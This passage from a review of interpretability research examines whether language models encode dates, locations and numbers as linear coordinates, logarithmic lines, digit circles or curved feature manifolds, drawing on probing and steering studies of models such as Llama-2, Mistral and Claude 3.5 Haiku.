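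Ridge probes on the static vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. The language models did considerably better. To find out why, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from the true and predicted coordinates, and each century's average from the true and predicted years of death, then correlated the remainders. A probe that used only perfect country features would score zero on this measure. All the representations, including those of Llama-2, ordered items poorly within their groups, and the language models' advantage came mostly from identifying the right country or century. Static vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which can distinguish between people who share a name, matched Pythia-2.8B on places and Llama-2-7B on year of death.

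This is the best evidence so far for the membership objection, but it is also compatible with a coordinate whose errors are about as wide as a country. Word statistics can supply degrees of closeness as well as shared labels. According to *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), how often two places or two dates occur together in text depends mainly on how far apart they are. The paper proves that, for word-embedding models, this is enough for linear probes to decode coordinates.

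The probe in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) searches for the functions of a date or location that the activations predict best, instead of assuming that the target is a year or a latitude. For works released between 1950 and 2020, the best function for Llama-2-7B was very close to the year itself, which supports the value reading. For US places, the best function was easier to predict than either latitude or longitude.

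Modell then rotated the leading functions to make each close to zero over most of its range. The rotated functions corresponded to individual decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, and many of the spatial ones corresponded to single US states. This is limited evidence for membership features, because the rotation is designed to produce localised functions. The five dimensions that contain the decade features also contain the nearly linear year. A linear probe can decode either from the same activations, so decoding alone can't determine which one the model uses.

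The basic decoding result also holds for newer models. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) probed 17 open models from five families, including Qwen3 and Gemma 2. R² for latitude and longitude was between 0.43 and 0.68 in every model and near zero with shuffled labels. Unlike in the 2023 study, larger models were not clearly better. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 0.53 for latitude and 0.67 for longitude, and the largest, with 72 billion, scored 0.58 and 0.45. But the test used only 45 cities, which makes the scores noisy and leaves too few cities per country to check their order within a country.

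### Editing a neuron or a city

All of these results concern what a probe can read. To see whether the model uses the information, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe. One neuron in layer 19 of Llama-2-7b correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model prompts about a famous song, film and book that ended with "was written in 19", fixed the neuron at a range of values, and recorded the probabilities of the next digit. In all three cases, changing the neuron could change the predicted decade. The experiment shows that the neuron influences the prediction, but with three works and a single digit as the outcome, it provides little evidence about whether equal changes in the neuron produce equal changes in the date.

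They also switched neurons off and listed the text that became hardest to predict. For one neuron that tracked location, this was mostly descriptions of climate, especially Köppen climate classification codes. For another, it was mostly sentences about the tallest volcano or the oldest city "in Europe". Both neurons correlate with coordinates, but the predictions that depend on them most are about categories, namely climate zones and continents.

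Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, edited the activations for city names in two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They used a probe to find small changes that would move the decoded location closer to or further from the city's true coordinates, then tested whether the city's country could still be predicted. Edits towards the true location raised accuracy, and edits away from it lowered accuracy. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that moving away hurt accuracy much more than moving closer helped. Some of the harm may be unrelated to geography, since many kinds of change to an activation make a model worse. And because the test only measured country predictions, it can't show whether the edits changed a coordinate or a country feature.

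### How few directions a birth year needs

Heinzerling and Inui trained their probes to predict the number that the model states, which is better suited to the question than the true value. For each of six properties (birth year, death year, population, elevation, longitude and latitude), they chose 1,000 well-known people or places and asked the model for the number.

Their method, partial least squares regression, builds a few directions one at a time. It finds the direction along which the activations covary most with the answers, removes the part of the activations that this direction accounts for, and repeats the search on what remains. After k rounds, it predicts the answer from the activations' projections onto the k directions. Principal component analysis also ranks directions, but it ignores the answers, so a direction may rank highly because it separates cities from lakes. This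 is one reason the 2023 study needed many more components, between 50 and 100 by Heinzerling and Inui's count.

For Llama-2-13B, whose activations have 5,120 entries, the results were:

| Property | Best R² | Directions for the best R² | Directions for 95 percent of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.91 | 7 | 4 |
| Death year | 0.84 | 12 | 4 |
| Latitude | 0.82 | 10 | 5 |
| Longitude | 0.79 | 17 | 6 |
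| Population | 0.79 | 5 | 4 |
| Elevation | 0.43 | 3 | 2 |

Across the four models tested, two to six directions were enough to reach 95 percent of the best score. That is very few compared with the number of dimensions in an activation, but one direction would be enough if the model stored birth years as a single coordinate and nothing else interfered.

Elevation was the exception in every model, with a best R² between 0.23 and 0.43. The target was the model's own answer, so errors in the model's knowledge of elevations don't explain the low scores. Either the activations at that layer didn't contain the information, or they encoded it in a form that a few linear directions don't capture.

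### Karl Popper's birth year and the population of Zittau

Heinzerling and Inui then added multiples of each direction to the activations at and around the name, over five neighbouring layers, and asked the question again. They scaled the edits to cover the range of projections found in the training data, so weights of −1 and 1 correspond to the two ends of that range. The table shows the birth years Llama-2-13B gave for Karl Popper, who was born in 1902.

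| Edit weight | Along direction 1 | Along direction 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 |
| 0.8 | 1941 | 2012 |
| 0.6 | 1932 | 1968 |
| 0.4 | 1932 | 1957 |
| 0.2 | 1902 | 1929 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 |
| −0.2 | 1882 | 1882 |
| −0.4 | 1619 | 1882 |
| −0.6 | 1619 | 1882 |
| −0.8 | 1888 | 1880 |
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 |

Along direction 5, the stated year almost always follows the order of the edits, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but it doesn't change in proportion to their size. The largest positive edit moves the year forward by 110 years, and the largest negative one moves it back by 22. The model answered 1902 for an edit of 0.1 and 1929 for 0.2, whereas a proportional rise from 1902 to 2012 would give 1913 and 1924. The answer stayed at 1929 for 0.3, and jumped from 1968 to 2012 between 0.7 and 0.8.

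Some steps would appear even if the model had a smooth coordinate, because the answer changes only when a different year becomes the most probable one. That can explain short plateaus, but it doesn't so easily explain why equal edits change the year by 44 years in one part of the range and don't change it at all over half of the negative side.

Direction 1 varied most closely with the model's answers but controlled them less well. Its rank correlation was 0.91, and moving along it shifted the year the model gave for Popper back to 1619 and then forward to 1888.

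The rank correlation can be high even when the answers change very unevenly, as they did for the population of Zittau, a town in eastern Germany. The unedited answer was 40,000. The first step upwards along the top population direction changed it to 10 million, further steps gave 1.3 billion, and from the middle of the range onwards the answer was 7.5 billion. The largest edit downwards gave 12,000. The rank correlation was again 0.98. The answers fit neither a linear scale nor a logarithmic one, on which equal steps multiply the population by the same factor, because the successive jumps multiply it by 250, 130 and about 6. Heinzerling and Inui suspect that the model falls back on numbers common in its training text, such as past populations of China and of the Earth.

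Repeating the edits on 100 new people or places per property gave an average rank correlation between edit and answer of 0.84 for birth year, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. The correlation was 0.88 for elevation, the property that the probes could hardly predict. Editing along a direction can therefore raise or lower the model's answer effectively even when the direction predicts that answer poorly.

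This may be because the direction encodes something more general than elevation. Edits along birth-year directions also shifted the stated year of death, with a correlation of 0.68. On average, edits in Llama-2-13B had a correlation of 0.85 with the intended property and 0.58 with the others. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.53. Some of these side effects are reasonable, since people born later also tend to die later. But Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may have shared directions for small versus large numbers, which it turns into years, metres or inhabitants depending on the question. If so, some of the distance along a "birth-year direction" encodes numerical size in general.

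### Later edits of years

Modell also edited release dates, on a larger scale. For each year from 1950 to 2020, he computed a vector from his probe, added 100 times that vector to the activation for the title of a song, film or book, and measured the probability that the model would name a year within two years of the target. Across 1,400 works, the edits worked to some extent in the first half of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers, peaked at layers 8 and 14, and had no effect from layer 20 onwards. Their success depended heavily on the target year. The experiment shows that the model uses this part of the activation when it states a date. It doesn't show that distance along any one direction sets the date, because Modell changed the target year by adding a different vector and kept the multiplier at 100.

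Two other studies from 2026 found coarser or more categorical representations of time. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) located a small set of directions in OLMo2-7B that carries the year in prompts such as "In 1850, there". It tested these directions by swapping in their values from a prompt with a different year and checking the tense of the verb that followed. The years ranged from 1000 to 4000, but tense depends only on whether a year is past, present or future, so the result supports what the paper calls a "year-type" more than a dated scale.

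*Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) used a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that approximates a feedforward block using features that are mostly inactive. It found about 40 features that reliably activate for each year from 2020 to 2024. The membership objection predicts features of this kind. But the search targeted features tied to a particular year, so it could easily have missed one whose activation grows steadily from year to year. Amplifying the features did not consistently override the model's assumed date, so they can't be its only representation of time.

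### Above, below and behind

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) studied the relative positions of objects in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct sentences such as "The cup is above the table", built from 61 objects and six spatial relations. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly.

They then tested whether the probe directions were arranged like physical space, with opposite relations pointing opposite ways. In the full activation space, left and right scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 means exactly opposite, above and below scored 0.45, and in front and behind scored 0.11. After they projected the directions onto a few principal components, all three pairs scored at least 0.98. Similarly, the vector for "diagonally above and to the left" had a cosine of 0.41 with the sum of the "above" and "left" vectors in the full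 space, and almost 1 after the projection. The spatial arrangement therefore accounts for only part of each direction, and the projection discards the rest.

Tehenan and colleagues also added these directions to the activations and asked the model where the object was. The answer matched the added direction in every trial for above, below and left, in 79 percent of trials for right, 62 percent for in front and 5 percent for behind. They suggest that "in front of" is hard to steer because it spans several tokens, but this doesn't explain the lower rate for "behind", which is a single word.

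The relations in this study are categories. A cup ten centimetres above a table and a lamp two metres above it both count as "above", and none of the sentences gave a distance. The probes and edits therefore support the view that activations encode whether each relation is present. They don't show whether the activation lies further along the direction for "above" when the object is higher up.

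## How the size of a written number is represented

A numeral gives an exact quantity, whereas "The cup is above the table" leaves the distance unspecified. The model also doesn't have to recall the quantity, as it does with a birth year. Numerals are therefore a direct test of whether distance along a direction encodes quantity. A model might store the size of 4,782 as one coordinate or in some other form.

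### Three codes for 4,782

On a straight line, each extra unit moves the activation the same distance. The step from 4,782 to 4,783 is as long as the step from 1 to 2, and 1,000 is ten times as far from 100 as 100 is from 10.

On a logarithmic line, equal steps multiply the number by equal factors. With base-10 logarithms, 10, 100 and 1,000 lie at positions 1, 2 and 3, and 4,782 lies at 3.68. The distance between 4,782 and 4,783 is about 3,300 times smaller than the distance between the numbers 1 and 2, so a little noise is enough to hide the last digits of a large number.

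A periodic code places a number on circles instead of a line. On a circle of period T, the number n sits at an angle of 2πn/T radians, and its coordinates, cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T), require two activation directions. One version uses circles of period 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Another uses a separate circle for each digit, with ten positions on each.

| Circle | Angle of 4,782 with periods 10 to 10,000 | Angle with one circle per digit |
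|---|---|---|
| Units | 72° (2 of 10) | 72° (digit 2) |
| Tens | 295° (82 of 100) | 288° (digit 8) |
| Hundreds | 282° (782 of 1,000) | 252° (digit 7) |
| Thousands | 172° (4,782 of 10,000) | 144° (digit 4) |

The projection onto any one of these directions is a poor guide to a number's size when the code is periodic. For example, 2, 8, 12 and 4,782 all have the same projection onto the first axis of the units circle.

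### Evidence for a compressed line

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave Llama-2 and Mistral models addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits and trained ridge probes on the activations. The probes predicted the base-2 logarithm of each number because the raw values covered too wide a range for a stable fit. "Linearly" in the title refers to the probe, which did about as well as a small neural network. The predictions correlated strongly with the targets at every layer, but fewer than half came within 1 percent of the true number.

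A high correlation is easy to reach on this dataset. It had equally many numbers of each length, and if these are spread evenly within each length, digit count alone accounts for about 99 percent of the variation in the logarithm. In the first layer of Llama-2-7B, the probe seemed to rely mainly on digit count, since its predictions for numbers of the same length fell into flat bands. By layer 10, its predictions also varied with the size of numbers of the same length.

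Psychologists have proposed a logarithmic number line for people too, because people compare 1 with 9 faster than 1 with 2, and 1 with 2 faster than 8 with 9 (*The Representational Geometry of Number*, 2026). In *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025), AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues looked for a similar line in six language models. They had each model repeat numbers close to successive powers of ten and computed the first principal component of the activations. This method doesn't use the numbers as labels, so it can't adjust the spacing to match them.

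They then calculated the ratio of each gap between consecutive powers of ten to the gap before it. This ratio is 1 on a logarithmic scale and 10 on a linear one. For comparison, they repeated the analysis with partial least squares, which does use the numbers as its target.

| Model | Rank correlation with size, no labels | Gap ratio, no labels | Gap ratio, numbers as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 4.65 |
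| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.93 | 1.33 | 1.93 |

In the analysis without labels, the numbers were nearly in order in five of the six models, and their spacing was roughly logarithmic or even more compressed. In the analysis that used the numbers as the target, every ratio was higher. The two analyses use different layers, and the figure of 14.87 is very uncertain, but a rise is what one would expect from a method that searches for a straight line.

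Some of the order may come from the length of the text. AlQuabeh and colleagues ran the same analysis on random letter strings about as long as the numbers. In Pythia-2.8B and Mistral-7B, the strings were also well ordered (a rank correlation of 0.89 in both), although the direction explained only about half as much of the variation as it did for numbers.

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) separated the effect of a number's size from that of its digit count. Under Weber's law of human perception, the smallest noticeable difference between two quantities is a fixed proportion of their size, as it would be on a logarithmic scale. Cacioli recorded activations for 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct and measured the distance between every pair. In each of the top 16 layers of both models, the distances matched differences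 between the numbers' logarithms better than differences between the numbers themselves. Log-magnitude accounted for 55 to 63 percent of the variation in distance after controlling for digit count, while digit count accounted for 8 to 15 percent after controlling for log-magnitude. The result was the same for cosine distance, so it doesn't depend on larger numbers having longer activation vectors.

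However, the choice of numbers favoured a smooth line. Of the numbers above 9, only 15 doesn't end in zero, so the test had little chance of detecting a code for the last digit. Cacioli planned to look for periodic codes only if smooth curves fitted badly, and they fitted well. He also points out that other smoothly compressed scales would produce similar distances, so the result doesn't show that the model stores a logarithm as a single coordinate.

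One possible reason for the compression is that small numbers are much more common in text. If a model has limited room for numbers, it makes sense to space the common ones further apart. Cacioli confirmed the imbalance in 500,000 web documents but didn't test the explanation by training a model on text with a different balance of numbers.

### One size in two notations

If a model has a general coordinate for size, 570 and 5.7 × 10² should have the same value on it. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, trained linear probes to predict the base-2 logarithm of numbers in both notations. On questions built from a single template, a Mistral-7B probe trained on both notations reached an R² above 0.998, with a median error of 2.3 percent. On text from arXiv papers, R² fell to 0.51 and the median error rose to 19 percent. Yuchi and colleagues think the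 probes on templated text had overfitted to the prompt format. Numbers in papers also play many roles, and the model may represent these in different parts of the activation space.

The probes transferred poorly between notations even on the templated questions. A probe trained on ordinary decimals had an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on decimals. The success of the mixed probe is therefore weak evidence for a shared coordinate, because the probe could have summed a separate direction for each notation, much as a latitude probe can sum directions for countries.

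### Evidence for circles

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that when Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. If the correct sum was 833, it was more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834. If the model represented numbers as points on a line, noise should instead lead to answers slightly above or below the correct one. The model also compared pairs of numbers that differed in one digit, and its accuracy was 94 percent when this was the units digit, 97 percent for the tens and 92 percent for the hundreds. On a number line, a difference in the hundreds should be by far the easiest to detect.

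Levy and Geva then trained probes to place each digit on its own circle. For numbers up to 2,000, the probes got every digit right 91 percent of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92 percent in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. In most other bases, accuracy was below 20 percent. A base-10 code is more surprising in Llama, which has one token for each number from 0 to 999, than in Mistral, which splits numbers into single digits. Probes that placed the whole number on a single circle recovered it less than 1 percent of the time. However, neighbouring numbers on a circle with 2,000 positions are only 0.18° apart, so a rough code for size would fail this test too.

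Other researchers found periodic codes with a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a series of vectors repeats at each period. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) is an early example. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed in *Convergent Evolution* that strong repetition at periods 2, 5 and 10 is poor evidence of such a code by itself. It appears in every language model they examined and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. They also trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same data. The LSTM had the stronger repetition at period 10, yet a linear probe could not read the last digit from its number vectors at all. For the transformer, the probe scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The average vectors for different last digits can be far apart while the individual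 vectors still overlap, and the Fourier transform doesn't reveal the overlap.

Probes that must identify the exact number give stronger evidence. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) studied the vectors that models assign to the tokens 0 to 999 before the first layer. They tested four probes, based on a straight line, a logarithmic line, binary digits and a set of sine waves, on numbers left out of the probes' training data. The sine-wave probe was the most accurate and was nearly perfect in almost every model. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose number vectors hardly resemble waves. It still made errors in only 0.05 percent of additions and 0.37 percent of subtractions, so accurate arithmetic evidently does not require a wave-like code at the input.

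In Llama 3 1B, the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted the vectors for these four numbers to fit the pattern of the rest, and the error rate on additions involving them fell from 17.6 to 13.0 percent. This suggests that the pattern matters for addition, but the experiment covered only four tokens.

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) extended the sine-wave probes to later layers and to numbers in ordinary sentences, including recipes and medical text. Accuracy was above 90 percent in most cases, and most failures were in the first and last layers. As with the logarithmic probes, accuracy depended on the training text. Probes trained on artificial arithmetic did poorly on ordinary sentences, but those trained on ordinary sentences worked on both.

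### How a line and circles fit together

A model can have both codes because they can occupy different directions in the same activation. Suppose a size coordinate indicates that a number is within 1 percent of 4,800, which leaves about a hundred whole numbers, from 4,752 to 4,848. If the circle of period 100 indicates that the number ends in 82, it must be 4,782. The circle alone can't distinguish 4,782 from 82.

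*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes an encoder built by hand in this way. It adds a term computed from the number's logarithm to circles whose periods are powers of ten. This shows that the combination is workable, though not that ordinary models learn it. The closest evidence for that comes from Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, who modelled the activation for a number a as a weighted combination of

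a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

A straight line combined with one circle makes a helix, and "Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" uses the same name for the version with four circles. In GPT-J, the first principal component rises almost linearly from 0 to 99 but jumps at 100, so even the straight part doesn't extend to three-digit numbers.

When a model encodes both a number's log-magnitude and its digits, the target of a probe largely determines which code a researcher finds. A probe for log-magnitude can reach a very high R² with errors of 2 percent, which are too large to tell 782 from 783. If the score counts only exact integers, the same direction looks almost useless, and only the digit code does well.

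A linear probe can also partly predict a number's value when no direction in the model encodes size. If a model stored the numbers from 0 to 999 only as three circles, one for each digit place, the best linear probe on these circles would still predict the value with an R² of about 0.63, because the coordinates of each circle partly correlate with the digit. An R² near 0.63 is therefore not evidence that the model has a coordinate for size.

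Probes for modern birth years can't be used to distinguish a linear scale from a logarithmic one, because a logarithm is almost straight over such a short range. The gap between the logarithms of 1950 and 2000 is only 2.5 percent smaller than the gap between those of 1900 and 1950.

### Comparing two numbers

The best evidence that a model uses a size coordinate comes from number-comparison tasks. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers. The activations for the numbers lie along a curve, but patching a single direction was often enough to change which number the model picked. To do this, they copied only the activation's projection onto that direction from one prompt into another.

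They also traced how the comparison works. An attention head in layer 14 copies the size of the first number to the position of the second and writes it along a new direction, so that the activation there contains

v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂).

Here y₁ and y₂ are the two numbers, v₁ and v₂ are nearly perpendicular directions, and f₁ and f₂ convert each number into a distance along its direction, not necessarily in equal steps. Neurons in layer 14 compare the two distances within limited ranges, and neurons in layer 15 combine these partial results. The model represents the result along another direction as a yes/no feature, with essentially two values, one for each possible outcome of the comparison.

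These experiments don't show how finely the size coordinate distinguishes numbers. Most used two-digit numbers at least 10 apart, so a coordinate for the tens digit alone would have been enough. Hindupur and colleagues don't claim that the model needs this direction, since it may have other ways to solve the task.

A model can represent numbers with clear logarithmic spacing without using that spacing. Cacioli shifted activations along a log-magnitude direction while Llama-3-8B-Instruct compared expressions such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". In layer 5, this changed the probability of an answer by about 3 percentage points, four times as much as shifts along random directions did. In layer 23, where the logarithmic spacing was clearest, the shift had almost no effect. The estimate of the direction is uncertain, because Cacioli fitted a probe with 4,096 weights to only 26 numbers. Mistral-7B-Instruct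 had the same spacing but did no better than chance when asked which of two ordinary numerals was larger.

Yuchi and colleagues found a similar gap between what probes can decode and what models answer. They asked seven open models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. A classifier trained on the activations at the end of the question was right more than 90 percent of the time, but the models' answers were right only 50 to 70 percent of the time. Training the models on the task raised their average accuracy to 91.6 percent, and it rose to 94.8 percent when the training also made the activations separate the two outcomes. Training the activations to encode log-magnitude more accurately did not help.

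When two quantities have different units, the one with the larger number can be the smaller quantity. For example, 110 cm is shorter than 1.2 m. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) tested whether models compare such lengths by converting them to a common scale. Accuracy was high when the lengths were far apart and fell sharply as their ratio approached 1. Models would also show this pattern if they used a noisy common scale.

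They then tried to predict how strongly Qwen3-4B-Base preferred one answer over the other. When the lengths were close to equal, their positions on a common logarithmic scale accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation. Two simpler cues, which numeral is larger and which unit is larger, accounted for 76 percent. Intervening on the parts of the activation that carry the differences between numerals and between units also moved the answer more effectively than intervening on the common scale. For this task, the model seems to weigh the two cues separately instead of using one coordinate for length.

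### Adding two numbers

Exact addition depends mainly on circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that models add numbers by adding angles, as on a clock. For 37 + 48, the positions on the circle of period 10 are 252° and 288°. Their sum is 540°, or 180° after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 5. On the circle of period 100, 133.2° plus 172.8° gives 306°, the position of 85. In GPT-J, attention heads move information about both numbers to the last token, feedforward blocks in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer.

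To test which parts of the code matter, they replaced the activation for a number with a simplified version and measured how much the score of the correct answer recovered. They tried the full helix, the circles without the line, and a polynomial in the number, which can describe a smooth scale of size but not a repeating pattern.

| Task | Original activation | Helix | Circles only | Polynomial |
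|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 2.93 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 4.84 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 4.55 |

Circles alone recovered most of the effect for addition and subtraction, and adding the line helped little. Size could still have mattered, because all the numbers were below 100 and the circle of period 100 also gives their approximate size. For division by 5, where numbers close together usually have the same answer, the smooth polynomial did as well as the helix. For multiplication, the helix did much worse than the original activation, so it is probably not the only code for numbers in these models.

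Levy and Geva tested digit circles by moving a digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should add or subtract 5. With "375 + 0 =", for example, moving the tens digit should make Llama 3 8B answer 325. The model gave the intended number in 10 to 15 percent of trials, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. Editing along a linear direction for size produced the intended number in less than 1 percent of trials. The model therefore uses the digit circles, but the many failures suggest that it also stores the number in another form, or that some of the information had already moved elsewhere in the model before the edit.

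Zhu and colleagues found signs that Mistral-7B represents both a number's whole value and its individual digits. A probe can read the approximate value of the whole number from the activation at its last digit. But when they patched the activation at one digit of 5678 in "5678 + 1234", the model answered as if only that digit had changed. For example, replacing the 7 with a 9 gave 6932, the correct sum for 5698 + 1234. The model apparently did not use the whole value that the probe could read.

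The results were different for the size of the answer. When they pushed the activation at the last token along the direction for the logarithm of the answer, the model gave a larger number in up to 73 percent of cases. For 2936 + 3519, the answer changed from 6455 to 12515. They used only one strength of push and counted any larger number as a success, so the experiment shows that this direction affects the size of the answer but doesn't test whether equal pushes multiply it by equal factors.

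## Quantities represented as positions on curves

Models represent digits on circles, which suit a pattern that repeats every ten numbers. They also use curves for quantities that don't repeat, such as a person's age or the number of characters so far in a line of text. Such a curve, or a surface if the property varies in two ways, is called a feature manifold. Each point on it represents one value of the property.

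### Why one dimension is too few

If a model with noisy activations stores a count between 1 and 150 as a distance along one direction, neighbouring counts have to be far enough apart to be distinguished despite the noise. With a gap of one unit, the vector for 150 is 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Normalization layers make such long vectors less useful, because rescaling squeezes the high counts together. With a much smaller gap, the model can't tell 41 from 42 because of the noise.

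The model could instead give each count its own direction, at right angles to all the others. That would use 150 dimensions for one quantity and make 41 as different from 42 as from 150, so a slight error in counting would produce an unrelated vector. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) argues that models avoid both problems by placing the counts along a curve in a few dimensions. Neighbouring counts can then be well separated while all the vectors have similar norms.

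To see how this affects projections, suppose counts from 0 to 90 lie on a circle of radius 1, with count n at an angle of n degrees and coordinates (cos n°, sin n°).

| Count | Activation | Projection onto (0, 1) | Projection onto (−0.71, 0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | −0.71 |
| 30 | (0.87, 0.50) | 0.50 | −0.26 |
| 60 | (0.50, 0.87) | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| 90 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.71 |

Both directions put the counts in the right order, but along (0, 1), the step from 0 to 30 is almost four times as long as the step from 60 to 90. A linear probe would find the other direction and fit the counts almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.999 if they are evenly spread, even though the model in this example has no straight scale.

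As with the two-coordinate birth years earlier, the probe predicts the wrong count when the length of the activation changes. For example, halving the vector for 90 lowers the predicted count to about 67. Steering in a straight line from count 0 to count 90 has a similar problem, because the line passes through (0.5, 0.5), where the vector is 29 percent shorter than that of any real count.

### Counting the characters in a line

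Gurnee and colleagues studied a curve of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models. The model had to predict where each line ends in text with a fixed maximum line width. Because the input consists of tokens and contains no character counts, the model has to add up the token lengths since the last line break, compare the total with the width of earlier lines, and work out whether the next word still fits. The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted the correct line breaks with high probability.

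The researchers began with linear probes. A probe on the activations after layer 1 predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985. This score is consistent with the value reading, but it can't distinguish a straight line from a strongly bent one, since counts spread evenly around half a circle would give an R² of 0.986. The researchers report that they made little progress until they looked at sparse features.

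A crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once, learned ten features that each respond to a range of character counts. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges are wider at higher counts. At most counts, two of the ten features are active.

The coefficient of one such feature rises towards the middle of the feature's range and then falls, so it does not measure the count. For example, half strength on the 35-to-55 feature fits a count of about 40 or about 50. The 45-to-65 feature distinguishes the two because it is active at 50 but not at 40.

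Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variation among these averages, which formed a single twisting curve. The ten features correspond to points spaced along it. Combining two or three neighbouring features reproduces the curve between these points quite closely, with slight kinks at the points themselves.

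The curve also has ripples. Vectors for nearby counts are similar, those for more distant counts point in partly opposite directions, and those for counts further away still are slightly similar again. The researchers attribute this to the small number of dimensions. In 150 dimensions, each vector could be similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to the rest, but the closest approximation in a few dimensions has ripples. The same ripples appeared when they simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, with each point attracting its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelling all others. Because of the ripples, the projection onto the direction for a count of 42 falls and then rises again as the true count moves away from 42.

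On this account, the activation's angle within the six dimensions, not its length, gives the count. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the length as the model's confidence in the count, but they did not study how the model handles uncertainty when counting.

Two interventions show that the model uses these dimensions. Removing them made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. The second intervention used a line 42 characters long, where the next word was "aluminum". It subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for a different count. Making this change in only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model started a new line. This confirms that the position on the curve matters, but it doesn't separate the effect of angle from that of length, because each average has its own length.

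### How attention heads compare two curves

To detect that a line is nearly full, the model has to compare the character count with the line width. It stores the width on a second curve, in the activations of the line-break tokens. An attention head compares two tokens by applying a linear transformation to each activation and taking the dot product of the results. The higher the dot product, the more information the head copies from one token to the other.

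The head can make the comparison because a linear transformation can rotate a curve. On the quarter circle, the dot product of a count at n degrees and a width at k degrees is cos(k − n), which is highest when the two are equal. If the head first rotates the count by 5 degrees, the dot product becomes cos(k − n − 5), which is highest when exactly 5 characters are left, whatever the width. If counts and widths lay on a straight line through zero, the dot product would be proportional to n × k, which grows with both numbers and has no peak where they are close.

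Gurnee and colleagues found several heads that rotate the count curve in this way, each by a different amount. A single head cannot distinguish every number of characters remaining. One of them, for example, gives similar outputs for 5 and 17. In a group of three, the first head's output changes most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters remain, the second's between 10 and 20, and the third's between 5 and 15. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, but their sum forms a curve in two dimensions that separates all the values.

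The model builds the character count in a similar way. In the first layer, each of the main counting heads writes roughly along one direction, and only the sum of their outputs forms the curve. Distance along one head's direction therefore varies with the count, but no single head gives a precise value.

The last step needs much less curvature. In its late layers, the model represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular dimensions, along only moderately curved lines. A flat boundary can then separate words that fit from words that don't. Given one real line break and one other position in the text, a boundary computed from average activations picks out the line break 91 percent of the time.

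Some tasks don't require the whole curve. In the number comparisons that Hindupur and colleagues studied, patching a single direction was often enough to change the model's answer.

### Days and months on circles

Engels, Michaud and colleagues made an early search for such shapes in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). They grouped SAE directions by cosine similarity, then reconstructed activations from one group at a time. In the reconstructions from three GPT-2 groups, the weekdays, the months and the years of the 20th century lay in order around circles.

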